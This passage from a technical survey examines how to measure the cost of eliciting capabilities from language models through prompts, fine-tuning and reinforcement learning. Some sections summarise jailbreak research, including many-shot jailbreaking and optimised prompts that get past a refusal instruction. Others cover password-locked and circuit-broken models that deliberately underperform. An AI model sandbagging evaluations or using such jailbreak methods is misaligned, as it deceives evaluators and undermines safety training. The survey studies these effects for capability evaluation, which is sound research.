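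Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a stricter measure of success, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both a correct answer and correct reasoning, with another language model judging the reasoning. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every K up to 1,024. Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that although the reward depends only on the final answer, it will on average favor sound reasoning if such reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

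Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about lucky guesses and read the reasoning by hand for problems that the models solved in fewer than 5 percent of tries. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, with easily guessed problems removed, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. In these small samples, guessing doesn't seem to favor the base model much. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the coding results, where base models also overtook trained ones, because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is rarely a lucky guess.

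So guessing can account for most of the correct answers when there are few possible answers, and anyone making a claim about large k should report how many there are. The researchers also disagree partly about which behavior they are measuring. Giving the right number for valid reasons is a different behavior from just giving the right number, and it takes more samples to elicit.

### Which crossovers hold up

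Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the curves really cross. Estimates at neighboring values of k reuse the same responses, so chance can produce a smooth, convincing crossover in a plot. Yang tested the difference between the two curves as a whole and required evidence that the trained model leads at some smaller k and trails at some larger one.

Of nine public RLVR models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. It no longer met it after a correction for testing many models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The curves for all four visibly crossed, but three of the crossings had no statistical support.

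The token limit also mattered. Base models tend to write longer responses, and a response that is cut off before giving an answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 30.6 percent of its responses, compared with 12.2 percent for its trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, that pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an unsupported one at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000.

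Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters led their base model by 7.6 and 11.4 points at one try but trailed it by about 2 points at 128 tries, and both crossovers had statistical support. One of the two was ProRL, which Liu and colleagues had developed and presented as evidence that longer training on more varied tasks expands what a model can solve. Two trained models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss, and one of them stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 128. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* claims in its subtitle that every gain at one try brings a loss at k tries, but that model's results show that the loss needn't appear in a benchmark average within 128 tries.

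For each of the two smaller models, the losses came from 33 problems (3.1 percent) that the base model solved at least once in 128 tries and the trained model never solved. Without these problems, both crossovers disappeared. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries, while ProRL succeeded in 105 tries on one and in none on the other. On the lost problems, the trained models mostly repeated a single wrong answer. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it finished correctly only 17.2 percent of the time.

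*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a mechanism consistent with this. When correct answers to a problem are possible but uncommon, a small batch of training samples may contain none, and the model can settle on a common wrong answer before it ever samples a right one. Training reduced the number of samples needed to elicit most behaviors but greatly increased it for a few.

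In another experiment, Yang trained one base model in several ways and sampled up to 4,096 responses to each of 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at about k = 200. At k = 4,096 they were 10 to 17 problems behind, though the uncertainty range for each gap included zero. A version fine-tuned on 1,405 worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead.

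The same work shows why extrapolating a pass@k curve far beyond the number of sampled responses is unreliable. With 256 responses, per-response success rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ will both usually produce zero successes. With 4,096 responses, the chance of at least one success is 98 percent at the first rate and 4 percent at the second.

These studies support a narrower claim than the original one. For open models of up to 32 billion parameters, RLVR mostly reduces the number of samples needed to reach solutions that the base model already reaches within a few hundred. There are a few exceptions. In Yang's clean test, each of the smaller trained models solved about a dozen problems that the base model missed in 128 tries. We can't tell from 128 tries whether those problems were out of the base model's reach or would have been solved in 1,000. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) lists work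 on both sides of this dispute, which remains open for longer training and for training that involves search or interaction.

### Prompts shorter than their output

A prompt can bring out a behavior with far fewer samples, but it can also carry the behavior in. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, found a simple way to limit this for one kind of behavior, the exact repetition of a text. Their adversarial compression ratio (ACR) for a model M and a text y is

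ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly y when it always picks the most likely next token, and the bars count tokens. They call a text from the training data memorized if the ratio is above a threshold, which they set to 1 in their experiments. The prompt then has to be shorter than the text.

The rule responds to a weakness in an earlier definition, which counted a text as memorized if any prompt produced it. Under that definition, a model that follows the prompt "Repeat the following sentence" would have memorized every sentence it was given. A prompt that contains the whole text is at least as long as the text, so its ratio under the new rule can't exceed 1. When the prompt is shorter than the text, the model has to supply whatever the prompt leaves out.

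Schwarzschild and colleagues search for short prompts by starting from five random tokens and using an optimizer built for attacks on safety training. If it succeeds, they try again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The resulting prompts often look like nonsense. For one chat model, a fixed request for a famous quote plus two optimized tokens produced a particular quote in full. When the researchers added an instruction not to give famous quotes, the model refused the plain request, but a new pair of odd fragments still produced the quote. Models fine-tuned to forget certain texts also reproduced them from prompts almost as short as before.

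Counting tokens can make a text look memorized when it isn't. With a vocabulary of 32,000, one freely chosen token can carry 15 bits. A model that has never seen a certain 20-token sentence might still predict it at 3 bits per token, or 60 bits in all, which would fit in four tokens. A ratio of 5 would then be possible in principle without any memorization. In practice, texts posted online after the models' training did not compress, so the optimizer doesn't seem to exploit this. Schwarzschild and colleagues also mention a threshold that would rule out such cases, which is in effect a baseline cost. It is based on how far another language model can compress the text if it has certainly never seen it.

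They note that "Count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a very long output, although the model probably computes the sequence rather than recalling it. This exception matters more here than it does for copyright. A high ratio of output length to prompt length shows that the model supplied most of the output, whether from memory or by computing it. Later work extended the idea from single texts to whole tasks by measuring the length in bits of the entire program that adapts the model.

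### How prompt length depends on the prior

In 2023, Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved a theorem about prompt length in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two text distributions, one with a small weight w that produces the unwanted behavior and one that behaves well. A prompt made of text typical of the unwanted component is evidence for that component, so it shifts the mixture toward it.

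The argument is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose each sentence of the prompt is, on average, d nats more likely under the bad component than under the good one. The log odds of the bad component start near ln w and rise by about d per sentence, so even odds take roughly

n ≈ ln(1/w) / d

sentences. With w = 10⁻⁴ and d = 1, that is about nine sentences, with about five more for 99 percent. Sampling without a prompt would take some 30,000 tries to bring out the same behavior with 95 percent confidence. Training that makes the behavior a thousand times rarer multiplies the number of samples by a thousand but adds only seven sentences to the prompt.

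The theorem depends on three strong assumptions: the bad component has a weight above zero, it remains distinguishable from the rest at every further sentence, and the attacker can write a long prompt in that component's style. A real model may not divide so neatly into components, and training could teach it to refuse such prompts.

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled long prompts with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. They report in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the attack grew more effective as exchanges were added, and that ordinary safety training raised the number needed without changing how fast each addition helped. The improvement followed a power law, so the simple model, which assumes a fixed amount of evidence per sentence, predicts the trend but not the exact curve. A behavior's rarity in ordinary use is a poor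 guide to how hard it is to elicit with a chosen prompt, and even a rare behavior can occur many times over a whole deployment.

### Locating a task and learning one

A model may use the examples in a prompt to identify which of its existing tasks the user wants, or to learn a rule that it didn't have.

In 2021, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues gave a mathematical account of the first way in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assumed that every pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as its topic and format, and that a model has to infer this concept to predict the text well. Examples in a prompt are then evidence about the concept. If a model knows 1,000 equally likely tasks, identifying one takes about 10 bits, so five examples that provide 2 bits each are enough. They proved that models can infer the concept from examples for an idealized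 kind of pretraining data, and reproduced the result in small models trained on synthetic text.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly. The examples still helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. A model learning the rule from these examples should have done much worse, so the result is a sign of task location.

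*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao et al., 2023) separates recognizing a familiar task from learning the mapping between inputs and labels. When the examples have random labels, the model can only recognize the task. Consistently replacing the usual label words with arbitrary symbols forces it to learn the mapping from the examples. Small models could already recognize tasks, and neither larger models nor more examples improved this very much. The ability to learn the mapping appeared in larger models and kept improving with more examples.

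So performance on one kind of behavior levels off after a few examples, while performance on the other keeps rising. Later models with longer prompts moved further along the second curve. In 2024, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that hundreds or thousands of examples could override biases from pretraining. That year, Google's Gemini team also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens containing a grammar book, a word list and some parallel sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. It is hard to call this elicitation of Kalamang, although the model's general skill at using reference works surely reduced the amount of material it needed.

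### Assistant behavior and refusals in base models

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues used a much smaller prompt. Their method, URIAL, places a short description of a helpful assistant and three fixed examples before every request, about a thousand tokens in total. With this prompt alone, strong base models scored close to their fine-tuned versions, and sometimes above them.

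They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. Given the chat model's answer so far, the base model's first choice for the next token matched the chat model's 77.7 percent of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2 percent of the time. Most of the larger differences were in style, such as greetings, transitions and warnings. This means the base model can continue an answer with little help once it has begun in the right manner.

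In 2024, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more established benchmarks in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* and found that it still fell short of instruction fine-tuning, especially with more capable base models. A thousand-token prompt is enough for a good score on assistant-like behavior, but apparently not for the best one.

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reported that several base models refuse some harmful requests when the prompt is formatted as a chat with an assistant, though less consistently than chat models do. A chat-style prompt was therefore enough to elicit some refusals from these models, without the safety training that many people assume creates them. One possible reason is that recent pretraining data contain conversations with earlier chatbots, including their refusals.

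### Can prompts only elicit?

Petrov, Torr and Bibi have produced the best-known results both for and against the view that prompts can only elicit what a pretrained model can already do, and that teaching it something new requires changing its weights.

Their 2023 paper, *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studies prefixes, which are vectors that a trainer optimizes and places before the input. They are more flexible than prompts, because they don't have to correspond to real tokens. In an attention layer, the part of a model that mixes information between positions, each position takes a weighted average of vectors from the others. A single prefix vector can take a share s of that weight, which changes the layer's output to

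new output = (1 − s) × old output + s × v

where v is a fixed vector that comes from the prefix. The prefix can push the output toward v, but it can't change how the position divides its remaining attention among the parts of the input. In experiments with small transformers, a prefix couldn't make a model trained only to sort numbers in ascending order sort them in descending order. If pretraining had included both orders, the prefix could select either. Prefixes could also combine skills that the model already had.

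A year later, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, the same three researchers proved that some transformers with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, given a suitable prefix. A single attention head can be enough. Also in 2024, Qiu, Xu and colleagues proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that one fixed transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if an ordinary prompt describes that function in the right way.

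The negative and positive results are compatible because they concern different models. The negative results describe what a prefix can't do to a given attention layer, and the small sorting model shows that this limit can matter. The positive results use weights specially constructed so that the model runs the prompt as a program. A large language model lies somewhere between these cases. It follows many written instructions it has never seen, but nobody has shown that it can follow all of them.

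Prompts can therefore sometimes teach a model a new skill, not just elicit one it already has, and the Kalamang case suggests that this happens in real models too. The prompt's length is a better guide to how much it could have taught. If a twenty-token prompt works, the model probably supplied most of what the behavior needs, because a prompt that short has little room for a new skill. But a prompt as long as a grammar book could have supplied a good part of it.

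## Cost in fine-tuning data, parameters and compute

Fine-tuning can add far more to a model than a prompt can, because it can change any of the model's weights. The amount of fine-tuning used is also harder to state, because researchers measure it in demonstrations, gradient steps, trained parameters or compute, and the same training run can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

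### What each unit leaves out

Counting demonstrations gives every input-output pair equal weight. The answer to a four-option question is one letter, which gives 2 bits of information to a model that considers all four options equally likely. A 500-token program contains hundreds of tokens the model might have predicted wrongly. The count also leaves out the number of training passes over the data. Greenblatt and colleagues found that many passes over a small set of demonstrations worked best.

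A gradient step is one update of the weights. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes which direction to move the weights to lower the loss, and moves them by an amount that depends on the learning rate. A hundred steps use 100 examples if each batch holds one, and 25,600 if each holds 256. A badly chosen learning rate can make a behavior seem to need more training than it does. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, therefore tests a range of learning rates for every condition.

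The number of trained parameters measures the size of a change, but not how much work it took to find or how many bits each parameter holds.

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations, combines data, passes and model size in one figure. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens each, and let the trainer go through them three times. Assume 6 operations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb that allows 2 for the prediction and 4 for the gradient. The run then takes

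7 × 10⁹ × (1,000 × 500 × 3) × 6 = 6.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

By the same rule, pretraining this model on 6 trillion tokens takes 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning therefore adds about one part in 4 million to the pretraining compute.

Pretraining taught the model many other things too, so its total is the wrong baseline for judging how much it contributed to a single behavior. A fairer comparison is with the training that the same behavior would need from random weights. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses this comparison to report the training needed to restore a subject that researchers had filtered out of a model's training data.

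Some papers give the cost in money. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, put the cost of training and evaluating their best model at 9 dollars. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and scores 43 percent on AIME 2024 with one try per problem. The figure excludes the cost of making the base model and would change with the price of computing.

### Demonstrations that open a password lock

Password-locked models allow a cleaner measurement because the experimenters know that the model has the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on code generation, competition mathematics, critiques of faulty code and MMLU. On every task except MMLU, fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations worked little better than fine-tuning on four. The researchers suggest that MMLU needs more demonstrations because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full response and is easier to memorize.

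On code critiques, the score rose quickly but stayed well below what the model achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues had improved the hidden skill with a form of reinforcement learning, and they think copying the reference critiques couldn't improve it as much. They also tried demonstrations written by the expert model that the locked model imitates when it sees the password. With these, the locked model came very close to its full performance on every task. The same number of demonstrations can therefore raise performance more when they show outputs the model can already produce.

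Demonstrations also restored performance on kinds of problems they didn't include. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as one area of mathematics or one level of difficulty, and tested them on the others. In mathematics, the models recovered as much performance as they did with demonstrations from every domain. On MMLU, the recovery varied by subject. When a model was locked on both code and mathematics, training on demonstrations of one also restored performance on the other. This usually worked even when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

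So an evaluator may not need demonstrations of the exact skill. But the result may depend on how these password locks work. One simple rule ("perform badly unless the password is present") hides every ability, so a little training against the rule in one domain can remove it everywhere. Abilities hidden for several unrelated reasons might have to be elicited one at a time.

The locks may also have been easy to open because they came from fine-tuning, which often makes shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to short lists of digits. On the same task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the numbers were still small.

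### Compute imported through demonstrations

GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for code and mathematics in these experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried demonstrations from Llama-7B, a much weaker model. The locked models then did better than Llama-7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. So performance can level off at very different heights as demonstrations are added, depending on which model wrote them.

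Measuring only the fine-tuning run leaves out the work of producing good demonstrations. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes the 1,000 demonstrations in the earlier example. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so writing 500,000 tokens takes 10¹⁸ operations, about 16 times as many as the fine-tuning run. This doesn't include failed attempts or the training of the larger model. A human expert's demonstrations can take even more work, since a two-page proof may be the result of a year's research.

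As with the search for a password, the work of producing demonstrations counts only for someone who has to do it. Someone who can download them still has to fine-tune the model, so only that work counts.

Training on worked solutions from outside the model also makes the result harder to interpret, because a solution may supply the step that the model lacked. This isn't a serious problem with password-locked models, since researchers have already seen their hidden skill. For an ordinary model, one useful check is to train on demonstrations that are too poor to teach the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues did something similar when they trained locked models on the weak model's answers. Correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks, and the weak answers are unlikely to have taught the models to do better.

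### Grades in place of demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write a good demonstration, but a person or program can still tell a good answer from a bad one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several kinds of reinforcement learning. In expert iteration, the model answers a set of problems, the trainer fine-tunes it on the best answers, and the cycle repeats. The researchers ran 50 cycles, keeping 64 of 640 answers each time, so the model generated 32,000 answers in total. Iterated DPO, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers to the same problem, used about 26,000.

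Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there was rarely a correct solution to reward. When the researchers locked a model to emit random tokens, reinforcement learning failed. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations avoids this problem because the demonstrations already contain correct solutions.

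With real models, reinforcement learning might have even fewer useful attempts to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so even its bad answers were attempts at the task. They also couldn't get PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work well. However, starting with some mediocre demonstrations often led to high scores in fewer steps. If reinforcement learning fails to elicit a skill, the model may lack the skill, or it may never have produced a first success to reinforce.

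### How the cost depends on the lock and the method

Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit-breaking to make hidden performance harder to elicit. This training technique disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs so that it can't produce a useful answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden performance of both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, but steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity, failed on both. On code generation, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model. They recommend fine-tuning when evaluators have the access to do it, and their results suggest that combining techniques helps.

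The number of demonstrations needed depends on how the trainer uses them. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of recovering performance from models that deliberately answer badly. Its method looks for attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose connections to related heads weaken when the model underperforms. It then trains a few parameters attached to those heads and leaves everything else fixed.

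On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that the researchers had told to underperform, this method recovered more performance with four demonstrations than full fine-tuning did with sixteen. For a success level between those two scores, the measured cost would be at most four demonstrations with this method and more than sixteen with full fine-tuning. The four demonstrations came from a pool of 400 questions that the researchers also used to tune every method's settings, so the result depended on more data than those four demonstrations.

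No method was best on every lock. Niyigaba and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, for two locked versions of a Mistral base model:

| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 26.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 58.4 |
| Training on selected attention heads | 52.3 | 57.1 |

An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would badly underestimate the password-locked model, and one who tried only prompting would badly underestimate the circuit-broken model. Scores from full fine-tuning on the password-locked model also varied by about 17 points between runs, so a single run could have given a misleading estimate of the elicitation cost.

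### Training a few random parameters

The work on locked models mostly counts data. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures how few parameters a trainer has to change. The score is the share of the possible improvement that training k parameters recovers:

G(k) = (score with k trained parameters − score before training) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before training)

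The trainer randomly picks which parameters to train and freezes the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters could be enough to close half of the gap, but closing 95 percent of it took thousands or more. Xu and Zhang had already trained randomly chosen parameters in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, matching standard methods on various tasks by using an unusually high learning rate. The later work trained several orders of magnitude fewer parameters than standard methods do.

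A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. If we measure the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale, we can write such a curve as

G(k) = 1 / (1 + (k₅₀ / k)ᵃ)

where k₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half of the gap and a sets how steep the curve is. For illustration, suppose that 100 parameters recover 50 percent and 10,000 recover 95 percent. Then a is about 0.64, and the curve predicts 19 percent for 10 parameters. Reaching 99 percent would take about 130,000. On a curve like this, the last 4 percentage points cost over ten times as much as the first 95, so a small change in the required success level can change the cost enormously.

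The logistic fit held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and when models had more compute for producing their answers. The paper explains the fit by treating each trained parameter as a place to encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. It suggests that the curve might help distinguish elicitation from teaching, but showing this would also require curves for skills the model certainly lacks.

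These parameter counts, like most measured costs, are upper bounds. If training 100 random parameters recovers half of the gap, ten might be enough with a better selection, a better learning rate or a less direct way of controlling the weights. The fitted curve therefore describes the results of this kind of training, and the curve of true minimum costs could have a different shape.

The percentages can also mislead, because they don't show the size of the gap. Recovering half of a 4-point gap adds 2 points, while recovering half of a 40-point gap adds 20. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that pretrained models already score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction following. The gap also depends on the data used for full fine-tuning, since a poor dataset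 lowers the fully fine-tuned score and makes a high percentage easier to reach.

### Reasoning gains from 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found that a less direct way of controlling the weights can indeed need fewer parameters. They started from LoRA, a common method that leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

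W′ = W + AB

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has about 17 million entries, but A and B have only 8,192 between them at rank 1, the lowest possible rank. Training a rank-1 pair for each weight matrix across all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still involves about 3 million parameters.

Their method, TinyLoRA, goes much lower:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the directions in which W acts most strongly, and the matrices P₁ to Pₙ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many layers can share. A TinyLoRA update can change many weights at once, but with 13 trained parameters it can only change them along combinations of 13 fixed directions.

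Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,500 school math problems. They report that its accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent with 13 trained parameters, stored in 26 bytes, and to 95 percent with 120 parameters. With supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers of parameters, the model reached only 83 and 84 percent. They estimate that supervised updates have to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

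They attribute the difference to what the model has to fit in each kind of training. A worked solution contains the useful reasoning along with the writer's wording and layout, and supervised training fits the model to all of it. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per response, but that bit concerns only success on the task. An update that can hold very little information therefore works better when it doesn't have to store the style of somebody else's solutions.

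The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues report a score of 88.2 percent for the untrained model, taken from another team's evaluation. From that baseline, training 13 parameters would add only about 3 points. The prompt and the method of extracting answers can easily shift such scores, so part of the larger gain may be due to format.

The results on harder problems are more convincing. After training on the most difficult part of the MATH dataset, the models had these average scores over six benchmarks, in percent:

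| Model | Untrained | 196 to 252 parameters | 392 to 504 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 52.8 | 59.5 |

Training 196 parameters recovered 87 percent of the gain from full training in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, but only 29 percent in the Math model. The Instruct models had already been fine-tuned to answer questions, so these few parameters were improving an existing assistant, and a model fresh from pretraining may need more. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5 percent of their best performance.

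The 13-number update is tiny in bytes, but finding it took much more compute than a typical small fine-tuning run. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four responses to each, produce 90,000 responses. If the responses average 300 tokens, generating them and training on them takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, 24 times the compute of the supervised run with 1,000 demonstrations.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

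In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. This raised the model's score on MATH500 from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, about the same score as training on roughly 1,200 problems produced.

The example consists of a problem and its final answer, without a worked solution. A single answer can't teach a model algebra, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the model. But a run of 1,000 steps, with 128 copies of the problem in each batch and eight responses to each copy, would generate about a million responses. Eliciting the skill this way therefore takes only one training problem but considerable sampling and compute.

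Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the model and that such training only has to change the style of its answers. For instance, writing longer solutions is known to help in mathematics and might take few parameters to learn. A base model can also lose marks because it keeps generating text after its answer or formats the answer incorrectly, and training on almost any problem could correct that.

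Both the 13-parameter and the one-example results depend heavily on Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74 percent on GSM8K, compared with 60 percent for a Llama model of the same size. The newsletter review *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??* calls the experiments "interesting but incomplete" and describes them as another example of reinforcement learning reliably improving Qwen's mathematics.

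Contamination may be part of the reason. Mingqi Wu and colleagues reported in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen2.5 can often complete a MATH500 problem when given only its first part, which suggests that the problems were in its pretraining data. If so, a small update could raise the score by helping the model recall solutions it has seen. The measured cost would be correct for familiar problems, but the cost of solving new ones may be much higher.

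Results on AIME 2024 don't rule out contamination, because the problems were public before Qwen2.5 came out. Problems written after a model's training would be a better test. Contamination of Qwen's training data is probably not the whole explanation, since Llama models also reached 85 percent on GSM8K with about 500 trained parameters. But all these experiments concern mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

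### Instruction following without examples of it

When we count demonstrations, we seem to assume that they show the behavior we want to elicit. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that they don't always have to. The researchers fine-tuned base models on responses without the corresponding instructions. The models couldn't learn from this data which response goes with which instruction, yet they followed new instructions reasonably well.

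A language model judged each model's answers against those of a version given ordinary instruction tuning on the same dataset. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the two were equally good. The base models won fewer than 10 percent of the comparisons, and the models trained only on responses won more than 40 percent.

The base models had already learned much of the link between instructions and responses. Given an instruction, they assigned a higher probability to a good response to it than to a good response to another instruction. But they assigned even higher probabilities to other text, such as more questions, so they rarely produced the good responses. Training on responses made responses in general more likely, and the base models' existing ranking of those responses then favored ones that fit the instruction.

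Responses to many kinds of request might still teach a model what good answers look like in general. Hewitt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on a single narrow task: poems, recipes, school mathematics, short Python programs or chess games. Every task except chess produced a model that also roughly followed other instructions. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, a model trained only on school mathematics usually wrote a normal-looking one. In comparisons with a version trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples, these models did clearly better than the base models, though their answers were far from excellent.

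The mathematics model needed training data before it wrote recipes, but almost none of that data was about recipes. A count of demonstrations should therefore specify what they demonstrate. If training on an unrelated task brings out a behavior, that is good evidence that the training didn't teach it. This effect also means that a developer who fine-tunes a model for one narrow purpose may end up with a general chatbot, and Hewitt and colleagues advise testing it as one.

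They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect and wrote a set of three rules by hand, in about 20 lines of Python. The rules give every possible next token w a score, which a softmax turns into a probability. The program multiplies this by the base model's probability and rescales:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where x is the text so far and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. One rule gradually makes the token that ends a response more likely, because base models tend to go on too long. Another makes a few tokens less likely throughout, including an opening bracket that the model would otherwise use to copy the formatting of the prompt. The third lowers the score of every token that the response has already used, which keeps the model from repeating itself.

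With these rules and no fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B won about 24 percent of its comparisons with a version fine-tuned on LIMA's examples. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on a single task teaches a model these particular rules. But the rules fit in a 20-line program and contain no recipes, poems or mathematics.

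## Cost as the length of the shortest adapting program

The three rules that Hewitt, Liu and colleagues wrote for Llama-2-7B form a program whose length can be measured in bits. A program can also contain a prompt, a fine-tuning dataset or a set of trained weights, together with the instructions for using it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure each of these by the length of the program that contains it, so prompt tokens and trained parameters can be compared in bits.

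### From a task to a number of bits

Here, a task T consists of its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S that rates an output for a given input. In school mathematics, the inputs and outputs are text, p describes how often each problem comes up, and S gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the input "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", the output "five" scores 1.

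The score of a program P is its average over inputs x drawn from p:

score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

The complexity of the task at success level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program has to contain everything it uses. A program that scores 90 percent on school mathematics would presumably be very long, because it has to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic.

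Conditional complexity lets the program read a model's weights θ for free. If P_θ is the program P with access to those weights, then

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose the shortest program takes a billion bits without the model and 5,000 bits with it. The model then supplies all but 5,000 of those bits and is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task for any budget b of at least 5,000 bits.

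These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Unlike printing a string, a task has many inputs and allows partial success, so its complexity depends on δ.

Stated more precisely, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, with a relatively small b and a relatively high δ. A task is complex if C(T_δ) is high, which rules out tasks such as answering "yes" to everything. A few tasks that need long programs wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because it is about many tasks rather than all of them.

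### Turning data, weights and prompts into programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues build three kinds of program, one for each kind of evidence people had offered for the hypothesis. Two of them store text compressed by arithmetic coding with the model itself.

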